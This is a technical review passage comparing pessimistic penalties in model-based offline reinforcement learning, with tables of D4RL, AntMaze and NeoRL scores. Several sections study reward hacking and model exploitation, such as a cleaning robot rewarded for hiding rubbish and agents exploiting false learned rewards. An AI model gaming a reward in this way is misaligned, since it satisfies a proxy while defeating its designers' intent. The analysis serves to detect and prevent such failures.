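Park and Lee's LEQ gives more weight to low targets than to high ones, but this does not always protect the value head. LEQ uses a single critic, so its low targets come from differences between imagined rollouts. If every rollout from Edge leads to the same overrated state, all targets are equally high and the critic learns 28.

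LEQ relies less on the critic because it uses ten-step targets. Park and Lee varied the rollout length on AntMaze and summed the success rates over the eight mazes. The total was 404.8 with five steps, 470.4 with ten, and 371.0 with fifteen, which scored zero on both of the largest mazes. They attribute this to a trade-off between errors in the critic and errors in the model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the same idea to rollouts of hundreds of steps.

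Park and Lee also compared LEQ's lower expectile with MOBILE's kind of penalty inside the same agent. (They describe that penalty as the spread of an ensemble of critics, which is not how Sun and colleagues define it.) With long targets, the total was 461.8 for the lower expectile and 338.9 for the penalty. With one-step targets, the totals were 373.5 and 339.0. Given how much the runs vary, the lower expectile's lead is clear with long targets and small with one-step targets.

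The original MOBILE scored zero in all eight mazes, but Park and Lee's further tests show that much of this failure came from learning too little from the recorded transitions rather than from the penalty. They rebuilt MOBILE with some of LEQ's technical changes and reached a total of 14.0. They then kept the penalty but lowered the weight of imagined data in the critic's loss from 0.95 to 0.25, which raised the total to 213.0. A higher discount factor and longer rollouts for generating starting states brought it to 285.3.

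### Subtracting value spread while planning

A planner can apply the penalty at the moment it chooses an action. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, do this for a robot arm that learns first from recorded data and then from at most 20 trials of its own. The planner scores an imagined sequence of $H$ actions by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t-\lambda u_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\hat Q(s_H,a_H)-\lambda u_H\big),$$

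where $u_t$ is the standard deviation of several value heads' estimates for $(s_t,a_t)$. The penalty applies at every step of the plan, and not only at the end where the planner uses the value.

Feng and colleagues built an ensemble of the value head alone. They say that copies of the whole model might measure uncertainty better, but extra value heads need little enough computation to run on the robot, and in their experience the spread of the heads' estimates was a good enough measure of uncertainty. Because the penalty applies only during planning, a designer can change $\lambda$ without retraining anything. The penalty also shrinks by itself as new trials fill the gaps in the data, whereas a critic that has learned low values needs further training to correct them.

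This design may catch Gap where RAVL does not. Feng and colleagues' value heads train only on recorded transitions, so their targets never include a false landing. When the planner considers the jump, the heads have to extrapolate, and their estimates may well differ. If those estimates had a standard deviation of 8, then $\lambda=2$ would subtract 16 from Gap's 19 and keep the planner on the road. The errors that value disagreement can detect therefore depend on the critics' training data. Critics trained on recorded steps can still differ about an action that nobody recorded, whereas training on the model's imagined steps teaches them all the same mistakes.

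On the real arm, the method did better than the same planner without these changes:

| Task | Plain planner, before trials | With penalty, before trials | Plain planner, after 20 trials | With penalty, after 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50% | 72% | 78% | 89% |
| Pick | 0% | 0% | 28% | 50% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 11% | 61% | 78% |

In simulation, before any new trials, Feng and colleagues' full method averaged 46.0 over nine tasks, while the plain planner averaged 11.8. But they also changed how the value heads train. To avoid overrating unrecorded actions, they borrowed a rule from implicit Q-learning (IQL), a model-free method that updates values only through recorded actions. IQL alone averaged 37.7. On the two AntMaze tasks, where the plain planner scored zero, IQL scored 54 and 62, and the full method scored 58 and 75. Careful value training probably accounts for a good part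 of the improvement, and the penalty during planning for some of the rest.

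## Which penalties catch errors in the learned reward?

An agent with accurate dynamics and values will still choose badly if its reward head is wrong. In the five-action example, the reward head is wrong for Unlabelled and Mislabelled, and penalties on doubtful dynamics or values leave both actions at 15. This gap comes from the theory behind these penalties.

### The known-reward assumption

The proofs for MOPO and MOReL assume that the agent knows the reward function. This is reasonable for the D4RL robots, because their rewards are formulas. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists two of these formulas. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a tenth of its squared motor torque. Hopper's reward is 1 for each step it stays upright, plus its speed, minus a very small penalty for torque. Anyone with the formula can compute the reward for an imagined step. When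 the reward comes from human ratings or an old log, the agent has to learn it.

Yu and colleagues address learned rewards in a footnote. They append the reward to the next state, so the error estimate $u$ must cover errors in both. MOPO's proof then needs almost no change. The value of an outcome becomes $r+\gamma V(s')$, which is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude, so $\lambda$ rises from $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or from 99 to 100 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$.

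A valid $u$ is hard to find. It would have to be large at Mislabelled, but the recorded rewards there are plentiful and consistent, so no estimate computed from the dataset alone could detect the error.

MOPO's practical penalty responds only weakly to uncertainty about the reward, because the reward is one output among many. Suppose a network predicts ten state variables and the reward, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The norm MOPO uses in its penalty is then 1.66. If the reward's standard deviation doubles to 1, the norm rises only to 1.87, an increase of about 13%.

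A known reward function can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues say that engineers usually control the reward function but may struggle to write one that produces the behaviour they want. MOPO's guarantee concerns the return under whatever reward function the agent has.

### Three kinds of reward error

Unlabelled is a case of missing data, and more labels would settle the matter.

At Mislabelled, the labels are wrong, perhaps because a sensor was faulty or a human rater misunderstood the task. More data from the same source would only lower the reward heads' estimated uncertainty around the wrong value. If the labels were instead inconsistent, with half the records giving 6 and half giving −6, every head would learn a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6. A penalty on disagreement between the means would not detect this problem, but MOPO's penalty on the predicted standard deviation would.

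The third kind of error is a learned reward that fits all the data but departs from the designer's intention elsewhere. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, mentions a cleaning robot that earns reward for visible cleanliness and might hide rubbish instead of disposing of it. Suppose the robot always put rubbish in the bin in the recorded data. Rewarding less visible rubbish and rewarding more rubbish in the bin would then fit the labels equally well. If every copy of the reward head learns to reward the absence of visible rubbish, they will all predict a high reward for pushing rubbish under a rug.

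An ensemble misses such a misgeneralized reward as easily as it misses a wrong label. But because the wrongly rewarded behaviour is missing from the data, a method that penalizes unfamiliar behaviour can still catch the error.

### What each placement does with a false reward

This table lists the learned $Q$ for the two actions with false rewards under each penalty placement. The last penalty, on reward-head disagreement, is explained below.

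| Penalty | Unlabelled | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Charge for dynamics disagreement (MOPO's form, λ = 5) | 15 | 15 |
| HALT after dynamics disagreement (MOReL) | 15 | 15 |
| Lower values on imagined data (COMBO, one backup) | 5.5 | 21 |
| Adversary over next states and rewards (RAMBO's game) | −10 | 15 |
| Lowest of several critics (RAVL) | 15 | 15 |
| Charge of 3 times reward-head disagreement | 3 | 15 |
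| True value | 3 | 3 |

Rigter and colleagues describe MOPO and MOReL as building their pessimistic models by changing only the reward. The size of this reward penalty, however, depends on uncertainty about the next state.

COMBO penalizes actions that are rare in the data, so it would also lower the value of an action with a misgeneralized reward.

RAMBO's adversary can lower $Q$ slightly more by changing the reward than by changing the next state, because cutting the reward by 1 lowers $Q$ by 1, while cutting the next state's value by 1 lowers $Q$ by only the discount factor, 0.9. Where the data contain no reward label, the adversary can replace a misgeneralized reward even if every reward head agrees on it.

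RAVL misses errors in the learned reward because its critics all learn the same false reward and so agree on it, as they do on Gap's false landing. The energy-based method of Fang and colleagues also misses them, because it measures disagreement only about the value of the next state. MOBILE measures the spread of whole targets, so it could detect uncertainty about the reward if each model made its own reward prediction. A planner whose value heads train only on recorded steps could also detect it, since those heads have to extrapolate to estimate the value of Unlabelled.

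### Penalizing disagreement among reward heads

The direct remedy for missing reward data is to train several reward heads and subtract a multiple of their spread:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat r_i(s,a)\;-\;\kappa\,\mathrm{std}_i\big(\hat r_i(s,a)\big).$$

At Unlabelled the heads average 6 with a spread of 4. With $\kappa=3$, the penalized reward is $6-12=-6$, and $Q$ is $-6+9=3$, which happens to equal the true value. With $\kappa=1$, $Q$ is 11 and the agent still prefers Unlabelled to Road. Any $\kappa$ above 1.25 reverses that preference, but a designer can't find this threshold without knowing the true rewards. The penalty would be the same if the true reward were 6, and the agent would then give up a good action.

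Mislabelled has no spread, so its estimate stays at 15 for any $\kappa$. If other penalties had already lowered Gap and Edge below 10, the agent would now choose Mislabelled and earn 3.

MOReL can use the same signal in its detector. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* analyses a variant that does this. The variant considers all models that fit the data about equally well, and calls a state-action pair known only if every two of them satisfy

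$$|\hat r_1-\hat r_2|+\gamma V_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat T_1,\hat T_2)\le\xi.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\xi$ is the threshold. The variant also replaces the predicted reward at an unknown pair with the penalty. With a penalty of −10, Unlabelled falls to $-10+0.9\times(-100)=-100$. The original rule would have kept the false reward of 6 for one step and given −84.

A short lemma shows that, in theory, this detector marks every pair missing from the data as unknown. For any model that fits the data, a second model that differs only in giving the missing pair a reward of the opposite sign fits equally well, so the two disagree about that reward. In theory, the detector would therefore catch the cleaning robot's error too, since some model that fits the data assigns a low reward to hiding rubbish. But a trained ensemble contains only a few of the models that fit, and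 they may all guess the same reward.

A reward ensemble does not by itself make an agent cautious. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trains agents inside a learned model of seven video games from the Procgen benchmark. The model uses diffusion, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, to predict the next screen from the last four screens and actions. A separate network with an ensemble of heads predicts rewards and the end of the episode. Güzel and colleagues call the ensemble's uncertainty estimates crucial, but their agent trains on the mean of the heads' predictions, so at Unlabelled it would receive a reward of 6.

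Averaging reduces errors that are independent across heads, but training still tends to steer the policy toward the errors that remain. The curriculum may even increase exposure to them, because it returns more often to starting states where imagined outcomes were better than the critic predicted. An overpredicted reward has this effect on imagined outcomes until the critic learns to include it in its predictions.

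### Discounting rewards on which annotators disagree

Singha's method, uncertainty-aware reward discounting (UARD), makes the agent account for its uncertainty when it chooses actions. UARD was designed for online learning and has no dynamics model, so its results are relevant to how to use reward uncertainty but provide little evidence about offline learning.

The method measures two spreads for each action. One, $\sigma_m$, is the standard deviation of five $Q$-estimates. The other, $\sigma_h$, is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated annotators assign. The ensemble therefore consists of value estimates, and only the annotators provide a signal about the reward alone. If $\mu$ is the average $Q$-estimate, the agent chooses the action with the highest score

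$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}.$$

With Singha's settings, $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the denominator is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. Unlabelled has a reward spread of 4 and no spread in its $Q$-estimates, so its score is $15/5=3$. Subtracting three times the reward spread from 15 also gives 3.

Division works badly for negative values because it raises the scores of uncertain actions. An action worth −10 with a total spread of 1 scores −5, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certainly worth −6. Singha shows that more uncertainty lowers the score when the average is positive, but this result does not cover negative averages.

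The paper's convergence proof uses a different formula, which divides the reward but not the value of the next state. In the example, this gives Unlabelled $6/5+9=10.2$, still slightly above Road. Dividing a positive reward can bring it close to zero but never below, so this formula could not produce Unlabelled's true reward of −6.

The main test is a grid in which the goal pays 10, each step costs 0.1, and a trap square pays 4 although the true objective penalizes it. Singha removed parts of the method on the smallest grid and counted visits to the trap:

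| Variant | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Five value estimates, no discount | 14.8 ± 3.2 |
| Both spreads measured, no discount | 13.5 ± 2.8 |
| Discount by annotator spread only | 9 ± 2.3 |
| Discount by value spread only | 4 ± 1.5 |
| Full method | 0 ± 1 |

Measuring uncertainty barely helped until the agent used it to lower scores. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, UARD made 274 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, 93.6 percent fewer than the roughly 4,290 made by a standard deep Q-network. Conservative Q-learning made about 4,367. It penalizes unfamiliar actions, but these agents had already visited the traps thousands of times and received the false reward each time, so the traps were familiar.

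The traps therefore resemble Mislabelled, which a disagreement penalty should miss. UARD could detect them partly because Singha built disagreement into the test. One simulated annotator has a noise level of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The method assumes that large reward errors come with large uncertainty, and the simulated annotators make that assumption true. If three annotators shared the same mistaken view of the trap, $\sigma_h$ would not detect the error.

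The agent also probably did not learn the task. On the ten-by-ten grid, 274 visits in 100 episodes add about 11 points per episode. An episode lasts at most 80 steps, which subtract 8 points and leave about 3. Reaching the goal would add 10, but UARD's average reward was 1.23, so it must have rarely reached the goal. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps without finding anything. Li and colleagues' robot had a similar problem when a large penalty made it stand still.

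Some of the reported figures also conflict. Singha gives the gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but the two returns, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart. Another table lists 10 trap visits for the ten-by-ten grid instead of 274. The direction of the result is clear on every grid, but its size is uncertain.

In another test, on the simulated robot Walker2d, UARD's return stayed near 110 while ordinary agents reached about 350. Singha considers the lower return better because a reference policy trained with a penalty on joint acceleration averaged 108.3. UARD could have ended up near that figure by avoiding exploits or just by learning slowly.

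### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A pessimistic agent can sometimes do well even if its reward labels contain no information. If every recorded reward is zero, for example, the penalty still discourages the agent from leaving the data, so it learns to stay within the data for as long as possible. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* named this effect and tested it by training about 16,000 agents.

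The simplest demonstration is a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. In 100 of the dataset's 500 episodes, the recorded agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, it walks into the lava, where the recording stops. An agent that imitates the data follows the majority into the lava. A pessimistic agent reaches the key, whether its reward labels are all zero, random, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The data doesn't cover what happens after an agent enters the lava, whereas an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely.

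The larger experiments tested five algorithms, none of them model-based, on 15 D4RL datasets with the same three kinds of wrong reward. For two of the algorithms, CQL and ATAC (which trains its critic adversarially), the table shows how many steps out of 1,000 Hopper and Walker2d stayed upright. Every trained agent in the table learned from data without the transitions in which the robot falls, which the researchers had removed.

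| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, reversed reward | CQL, true reward | CQL, zero reward | CQL, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 22 | 567 | 714 | 959 | 17 | 42 | 6 |
| Hopper medium | 457 | 840 | 1,000 | 998 | 504 | 595 | 962 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 197 | 1,000 | 905 | 910 | 116 | 25 | 154 |
| Walker2d medium | 840 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 130 | 105 | 322 |

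Reversing Hopper's reward subtracts 1 from the robot's reward for every step it stays upright, so an ordinary agent should learn to fall at once. ATAC still kept the robot upright for nearly the whole episode, even when trained on data from random behaviour, where the robot typically fell after 22 steps. On Hopper medium, policies trained on wrong rewards also scored well on the true task.

CQL did badly on most of these datasets, but the wrong rewards are probably not the main cause. On Walker2d medium, it did about as badly with the true reward when the falls were missing from the data, but stayed upright for 991 steps when they were included.

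The method depends on removing the falls, because if the data contain falls as ordinary endings, an agent can stay within the data by falling. The researchers also used scores from the simulator to choose each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for every dataset and every kind of reward. A designer who had only wrong rewards could not tune it this way.

The theory gives two conditions for success. The agent must be pessimistic enough that it approximately solves a constrained problem,

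$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $c$ is 1 for state-action pairs outside the data and 0 inside. In addition, the data must have what the paper calls a positive bias, so that any policy that nearly solves this problem also does well under the true reward. Data from an optimal policy satisfy this, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. So do data in which longer episodes are better ones, as on Hopper medium, where a robot that falls earns nothing more. The theory also requires the data to cover what the best policy does.

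On HalfCheetah, the second condition usually fails. Every recorded episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. On datasets other than the expert one, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d contain many kinds of behaviour, so an agent can stay within the data in many ways. On these datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly scored lower than agents trained with true ones, even when the robot stayed upright.

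Varied data help model-based methods by improving the dynamics model, but they also give the agent more freedom to follow a false reward without leaving the data. In the five-action example, the action Mislabelled appears often in the data, so an agent can choose it and still stay close to the data.

Designers could use the effect on purpose by filtering the data. In tests on 16 safety datasets, the researchers removed every transition marked as unsafe and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. These agents performed comparably to specialized safety methods on most tasks but were less safe on tasks where they had to move in circles.

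The MOPO and MOReL variants appear only in the paper's theory. For the MOReL variant, the researchers prove that its shortfall goes to zero as the dataset grows, for every reward function that matches the labels on the data and stays within fixed limits elsewhere. Combined with positively biased data, this gives MOReL the same protection against wrong rewards. The bound on the shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions.

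The paper states the same property for MOPO but omits the proof. The property requires the penalty outside the data to be about as large as the largest possible value, or around 100 at $\gamma=0.99$ with rewards up to 1. MOPO's tuned penalties are not guaranteed to have this property.

It is unknown whether either method would pass the reversed-reward test in practice, and there is reason to doubt that MOReL would. In Kidambi and colleagues' practical version, a robot that leaves the data on Hopper receives a single reward, set 50 below the lowest in the dataset. Under reversed rewards, a robot that stands still receives −1 per step, for a discounted total of about −100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Leaving the data would therefore give a higher return unless some recorded reward is below −50.

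### Model exploitation as reward hacking

Reward hacking is the usual name for behaviour that scores well under the agent's reward function and badly under the intended one. It closely resembles model exploitation, in which the false prediction concerns the next state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives both a common definition in terms of rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $T$. Two dynamics models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

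$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Two reward functions are hackable if they reverse the ranking of some pair of policies in the same way while the dynamics stay fixed.

The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. For example, if we keep the true dynamics, in which the jump fails, but raise the reward for jumping from 1 to 19, Gap is worth 19, as it was in the learned model, and again ranks above Road.

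The general construction uses a count of how often each policy visits each state-action pair under the true dynamics, with later visits discounted. The new reward for a pair is the count for $\pi'$ minus the count for $\pi$. The difference between the two policies' returns is then a sum of squares, so $\pi'$ always has the higher return. The construction requires the true dynamics and a pair of policies that the model misranks, so the agent can't use it to find its errors.

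The reverse does not hold, and the paper gives a counterexample with two actions. In every state, the true reward is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, and the false reward swaps these values. One policy always takes $a_1$ and the other always takes $a_2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, their returns are 10 and 0 under the true reward and 0 and 10 under the false reward, so the two reward functions are hackable. But changing the dynamics can't reverse the ranking of these policies, because the reward depends only on the action and each policy always takes the same one, so their returns are the same under every dynamics model.

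An agent that trains on the false reward prefers $a_2$ and earns nothing. Pessimism about the next state cannot correct this, however strong it is. No state is worse than another, so even an adversary that could choose any next state would not change either policy's return. A penalty for uncertain dynamics would help only if the model happened to be less certain about $a_2$, so the agent needs to account for uncertainty in the reward itself.

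The example depends on comparing only these two policies. If a policy could take $a_1$ in some states and $a_2$ in others, the dynamics would affect how often it took each, and a false model could change the ranking. More generally, the paper proves that for a rich enough set of policies, any two dynamics models rank some pair in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds for reward functions. An imperfect reward head will therefore almost always misrank some policies, so the important question is how large the misrankings are.

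For dynamics, the paper answers this with a safe horizon. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two models differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation at every state and action. They can't reverse a ranking by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions as long as

$$\frac1{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a model error of one percent and $\varepsilon=1$, the right side is 11, which allows a discount of up to about 0.91. At $\gamma=0.99$ the left side is 100, and the condition holds only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 49.7. Returns at that discount can't exceed 100, so a model with one percent error may rank one policy above another whose true return is higher by nearly half the full range.

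The false rewards at Unlabelled and Mislabelled do damage because each is wrong by 12. A small reward error does much less harm. If the reward head is never wrong by more than 0.01, each policy's return shifts by at most $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$. So if the model reverses the ranking of two policies, the true and predicted gaps between their returns cannot both exceed 1. The effect of reward errors on return grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of small dynamics errors grows roughly with its square, because one wrong transition can change all later rewards.

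## How do the placements compare on the same tests?

MOPO, MOReL, COMBO and RAMBO each put pessimism in a different place. All four have D4RL scores, but those scores alone may not show which placement is best. The table below gives totals by dataset type, using scores that Rigter and colleagues published in 2022. The last column covers six AntMaze datasets, where a score is roughly the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

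| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Robot total | AntMaze total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO (predicted reward) | 43.7 | 117.3 | 176.7 | 75.7 | 413.4 | 0 |
| MOReL (rollout) | 116.5 | 215.3 | 183.6 | 257.6 | 773.0 | 0 |
| COMBO (values of imagined data) | 63.7 | 224.6 | 184.2 | 297.2 | 769.7 | 137.6 |
| RAMBO (model) | 73.1 | 257.3 | 250.5 | 245.3 | 826.2 | 67.0 |
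| CQL (model-free) | 28.7 | 199.4 | 232.3 | 307.0 | 767.4 | 303.6 |
| IQL (model-free) | not given | 192.0 | 212.8 | 287.8 | 692.6 | 378.0 |
| Imitation | 13.5 | 71.7 | 61.5 | 154.1 | 300.8 | 120.0 |

At face value, an adversarial model works best and a reward penalty is not much better than imitating the data. But the order depends on which datasets are counted. MOReL's total is three points higher than COMBO's because it leads by 53 points on the random datasets and trails by 50 on the other nine. RAMBO leads on medium and medium-replay data but falls behind both on medium-expert data.

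On AntMaze, the model-free methods score much higher than the model-based ones. COMBO scores all of its 137.6 points in the smallest maze, where imitation also scores all of its 120. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based agents are too aggressive in these mazes and collide with the walls. The zeros for MOPO and MOReL are weak evidence about placement, because Park and Lee got a MOBILE-style agent to score well above zero by changing other parts of the training.

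### Four methods in three tables

These totals are history, and not very reliable history. The same four methods come out in a different order in each of three papers. The most recent is by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VIPO*, a method that trains the dynamics model so that values computed through it agree with values learned directly from the data. (The first and third columns are sums of the twelve scores in each paper.)

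| Method | COMBO's paper, 2021 | RAMBO's paper, 2022 | VIPO's paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 440.0 | 413.4 | 844.0 |
| MOReL | 773.0 | 773.0 | 773.0 |
| COMBO | 802.0 | 769.7 | 802.0 |
| RAMBO | – | 826.2 | 812.4 |

MOPO goes from last to first, although its penalty stays in the same place.

Reported scores for the same method can differ between papers, partly because D4RL's robot datasets exist in several versions. MOPO's score on HalfCheetah medium, for example, is 42.3 in COMBO's paper and 69.5 in RAMBO's. According to Rigter and colleagues, the original MOPO, COMBO and CQL papers used version 0, and version 2 contains better-performing behaviour. The datasets can also differ in size. Fu and colleagues described a Walker2d medium-replay dataset of about 100,000 steps, while the one Chen and colleagues use has 301,698.

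Both papers report these as version 2 results, so the dataset version can't explain the jump from 413.4 to 844.0. Rigter and colleagues took the lower scores from another paper, while Sun and colleagues got the higher ones by retraining MOPO for their work on MOBILE. On Walker2d medium-expert, MOPO scores −0.3 in one set of results, which is no better than random, and 112.9 in the other, which is better than the expert. The gap evidently comes from differences in implementation or tuning.

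Copying scores between papers adds more confusion. The COMBO and RAMBO papers give the same twelve scores for MOReL, but one compares them with version 0 results and the other with version 2 results, so at least one table mixes versions. Eight of COMBO's twelve scores in the 2022 table match its original paper to the decimal, so they are probably version 0 results under a version 2 label. The 812.4 for RAMBO equals the total that Rigter and colleagues reported for a weaker variant, which starts from a random policy instead of one trained to imitate the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* swaps RAMBO's medium and medium-replay scores.

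### What else differs between the methods

Even a table with fresh runs on one version would compare whole systems.

| Method | Imagined data for the policy | Measure of uncertainty | How the designers chose settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | rollouts of 1 or 5 steps | largest predicted spread | scores in the simulator |
| MOReL | rollouts of 400 or 500 steps | largest gap between mean predictions | scores in the simulator |
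| COMBO | rollouts of 1 or 5 steps | none | a rule that needs no simulator |
| RAMBO | rollouts of 2 or 5 steps | none | best of three settings in the simulator |

Any of these differences can matter more than the placement. Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's score on Hopper medium-expert by about 80 points by retuning it, without moving the penalty.

Access to the simulator also helps some methods more than others. RAMBO leads COMBO by 56 points in the 2022 table, but COMBO's settings were chosen without the simulator. When RAMBO's settings are chosen the same way, its lead shrinks to 16 points. Its total is then 785.5, below the 802.0 reported in COMBO's own paper.

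MOPO's results depend heavily on its measure of uncertainty. To test this measure, Chen and colleagues picked 1,000 transitions from Walker2d medium-replay, found all the similar ones (49,952 in total), and trained models after deleting a growing share of them. A good measure should rise at the 1,000 chosen transitions as similar data is removed. MOPO's measure hardly changed with ordinary models but rose steadily with VIPO's. MOPO may therefore score poorly because its uncertainty estimate is poor, and subtracting a better estimate in the same place might work well.

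### Tasks with recomputed rewards

COMBO's paper also compares methods on three tasks that differ from the ones the data was collected for: halfcheetah-jump, ant-angle and sawyer-door-close. In sawyer-door-close, a robot arm has to learn to close a door using data from policies trained to open it.

| Task | Best recorded episode | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump (return) | 1808.6 | 5308.7 | 4016.6 | 3228.7 | 741.1 |
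| ant-angle (return) | 2311.9 | 2776.9 | 2530.9 | 2660.3 | 2473.4 |
| sawyer-door-close (success) | 100% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

This comparison of COMBO and MOPO is fairer than the D4RL totals. Yu, Kumar and colleagues built COMBO on MOPO's code, kept its rollout lengths, and again chose COMBO's settings without the simulator. The two methods still differ in learning rates and how much recorded data each batch contains. COMBO's lead of about 1,290 on halfcheetah-jump is probably real, because it is more than twice the margin of error on COMBO's average (±575.5).

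The case for COMBO is weaker on ant-angle, where all four methods are within about 300 points of each other. MOPO, which penalizes the reward on uncertain steps, beats MOReL, which ends the episode at them, by almost 800 points on halfcheetah-jump but loses to it by about 130 on ant-angle. In the door task, some recorded episodes already succeed (5 percent on average), so the agent doesn't have to discover the behaviour itself. RAMBO's paper doesn't include any of the three tasks.

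These results, also from 2021, support penalizing imagined data when the new task differs from the recorded one, but the comparison includes none of the later methods below.

### Where recent methods stand

By 2026, several methods average 80 or more on the twelve robot datasets. The table gives averages, so RAMBO's 826.2 corresponds to 68.9.

| Method | Where the pessimism acts | Average |
|---|---|---|
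| MOPO, retrained | predicted reward | 70.3 |
| VIPO's model with MOPO's penalty | predicted reward | 74.4 |
| LEQ | critic's loss on imagined data | 76.9 |
| RAVL | value head | 77.3 |
| MOBILE | critic's target | 80.0 |
| MC-ETM | critic's target, plus stopping | 80.8 |
| VIPO's model with MOBILE's penalty | critic's target | 83.6 |

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports an average of 80.1 for its own agent, which uses no uncertainty penalty, and averages between 80.9 and 81.5 for three more conservative methods (MoMo, ADMPO and SUMO).

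Chen and colleagues changed only the dynamics model in each method, not how the method trains its policy. The new model added 4.1 points to MOPO and 3.6 to MOBILE. These gains are as large as the whole spread from MOBILE to the top of the table, so the order of the leading methods could easily be due to their models. Fang and colleagues report that MC-ETM leads MOBILE by 0.8 points, but this is too small to credit to its stopping rule, especially since MC-ETM also uses a different kind of model.

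The gaps are wider on NeoRL, a benchmark with the same three robots but narrower data, collected by more deterministic policies. Chen and colleagues list average scores of 28.5 for MOPO, 56.1 for CQL, 60.7 for MOBILE and 73.3 for VIPO with MOBILE's penalty. A weak penalty seems to hurt performance more on narrow data than on D4RL, though MOPO's history on D4RL is a reason to suspect that it was poorly tuned here too.

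VIPO's model raised LEQ's average score over six AntMaze mazes from 61.0 to 64.9. The score rose by more than 20 points in each of the two large mazes but fell from 55.8 to 26.5 in one of the largest.

### Has anyone moved only the penalty?

A controlled test would move the penalty while keeping the model, the uncertainty measure, the rollout length and the tuning fixed. None of the papers behind these tables reports such a test for all five placements, though a few of their experiments come close.

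The 10-point gap between the average scores of MOPO and MOBILE is mostly evidence about their uncertainty estimators, not about whether to penalize the reward or the value. MOBILE's target is $r-\lambda u+\gamma Q(s',a')$, which is the same whether $\lambda u$ is subtracted from the reward or from the whole target. The methods differ in $u$, which measures spread in the predicted state for MOPO and spread in value for MOBILE. About two thirds of the gap comes from two datasets, Hopper medium and Hopper medium-expert.

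Fang and colleagues removed MC-ETM's penalty and stopping rule one at a time and found that removing the penalty hurt performance more. But the stopping rule uses the model's energy, while the penalty uses disagreement about value, so the test changes both the signal and the placement. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* also varies a reward penalty and a stopping threshold separately in one codebase. However, its rollouts keep the critic's estimate when they stop, so the threshold is not a version of MOReL's HALT.

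The most closely matched comparison uses camera images. LOMPO applies a reward penalty like MOPO's to a model that works on compressed images. Yu, Kumar and colleagues built the image version of COMBO on LOMPO's code and kept its parameters, but penalized the critic instead of the reward. On four datasets of a walking robot, the average score was 65.4 with the reward penalty and 66.1 with the critic penalty. On a door-opening task with mixed data, both methods succeeded every time. When all the data came from an expert, the method with the reward penalty never succeeded, while the one with the critic penalty succeeded in 96.7 percent of attempts.

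The placement made a large difference on only one of the six datasets and almost none on the others. That dataset is narrow and rewards only success, so a misjudged penalty is likely to hurt performance there. Each result comes from three training runs, and some settings are specific to COMBO, so this is only weak evidence that the critic is the safer place for the penalty on narrow data.

Two further tests by Yu, Kumar and colleagues keep the penalty in the critic but change which states it applies to. The first adds CQL's penalty, which applies to recorded states, to an ordinary model-based agent. On ant-angle, this agent got a return of 809, below that of the average recorded episode, while COMBO got 2,765. Penalizing values at recorded states evidently didn't control the values of imagined states.

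In the second test, COMBO's penalty acts either at imagined states only or at a mixture of imagined and recorded states:

| Dataset | Imagined states only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 97.2 | 56.0 |
| Walker2d medium | 1.8 | 81.9 |

This is a much smaller change than moving the penalty from the reward to the critic, yet it determines whether Walker2d can walk, and the better choice differs between the two robots. There may be no general ranking of placements, at least for methods this sensitive.

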